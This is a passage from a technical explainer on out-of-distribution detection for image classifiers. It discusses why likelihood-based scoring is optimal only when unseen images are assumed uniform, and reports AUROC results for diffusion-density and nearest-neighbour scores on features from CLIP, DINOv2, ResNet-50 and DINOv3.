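Järve and colleagues also prove that likelihood is the optimal score under one assumption. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best way to rank images is by the ratio

r(z) = p(z | OOD) / p(z | familiar)

If OOD images are spread uniformly over this region, p(z | OOD) is a constant c, and r(z) = c / p(z | familiar). Ranking images by low density is then the same as ranking them by r, and no other score has a higher AUROC. Bishop had already shown that a density threshold gives the best decisions in this case.

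The proof and the criticism start from the same ratio and differ only in what they assume about its numerator. Real unseen classes are unlikely to be uniform; in the first example, the dogs all landed on the cats. Also, "optimal" means only that no other score does better with the same features. If unseen and familiar images both filled the region evenly, the optimal AUROC would be 0.5.

Uniformity, like density, depends on the coordinates. If the amounts of light in a set of pictures are uniformly distributed, their stored brightness values are not. Järve and colleagues suggest that there may always be a change of coordinates that makes the OOD images uniform, and leave this for future work. For a single continuous feature, replacing each value with the share of OOD images below it achieves this. But calculating that share requires knowing the OOD images, and Li, Lu and colleagues say a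 detector lacks that information. Järve and colleagues also cite a proof by Fang and colleagues that no detector can learn to recognise every kind of OOD image from familiar data alone.

The replies therefore answer the older objection about house numbers, at least for the networks tested, but not the objections about missing and irrelevant features. Still, these detectors are hard to call useless when they reach an AUROC above 0.9 on many far-OOD sets. Li, Lu and colleagues show, however, that success on one kind of OOD image does not carry over to other kinds.

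### Better features instead of better densities

Later work suggests that the choice of features matters more than the choice of density estimator. In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, Bhuyan (2026) trained diffusion models on features from three networks, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

| Features and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10-C (damaged photographs) |
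|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, diffusion density | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2, diffusion density | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50, diffusion density | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |

Each network's density had a weakness. DINOv2's density detected unseen classes well but barely responded to damage, because its training makes its features insensitive to it. Nearest neighbours beat the diffusion model on all three sets when both used DINOv2 features. Bhuyan combined the three networks by using the strongest warning from any of them, and scored at least 0.94 on each set. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, however, the combination scored only 0.806 on SVHN.

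*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports a related weakness. A kernel density estimate on a classifier's features detected ink marks with an AUROC of 0.807 when the marks looked like the part of the image the classifier relies on, but 0.557 when they looked different. A person might expect the different-looking marks to stand out more.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared Mahalanobis distance with a diffusion-based score on 59 combinations of network and task. Both scores performed better with stronger networks, and the difference between them nearly disappeared. With the diffusion-based score, a large network from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 photographs with an AUROC of 0.943, without labels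 or further training. This is a hard test because the two sets contain similar animals and vehicles.

These networks avoid the problem of the three-class classifier because they were trained on broad collections of images that include both dogs and cats. An "unseen" class is then one missing from the user's own training set, not necessarily from the network's. Broad training does not help when the subject is also missing from the broad collection. Ding and colleagues trained only on healthy tissue, then used diffusion density to find tumours in microscope images. The AUROC was 0.894 with features from Uni, a network trained on microscope images, and 0.613 with features from DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs.
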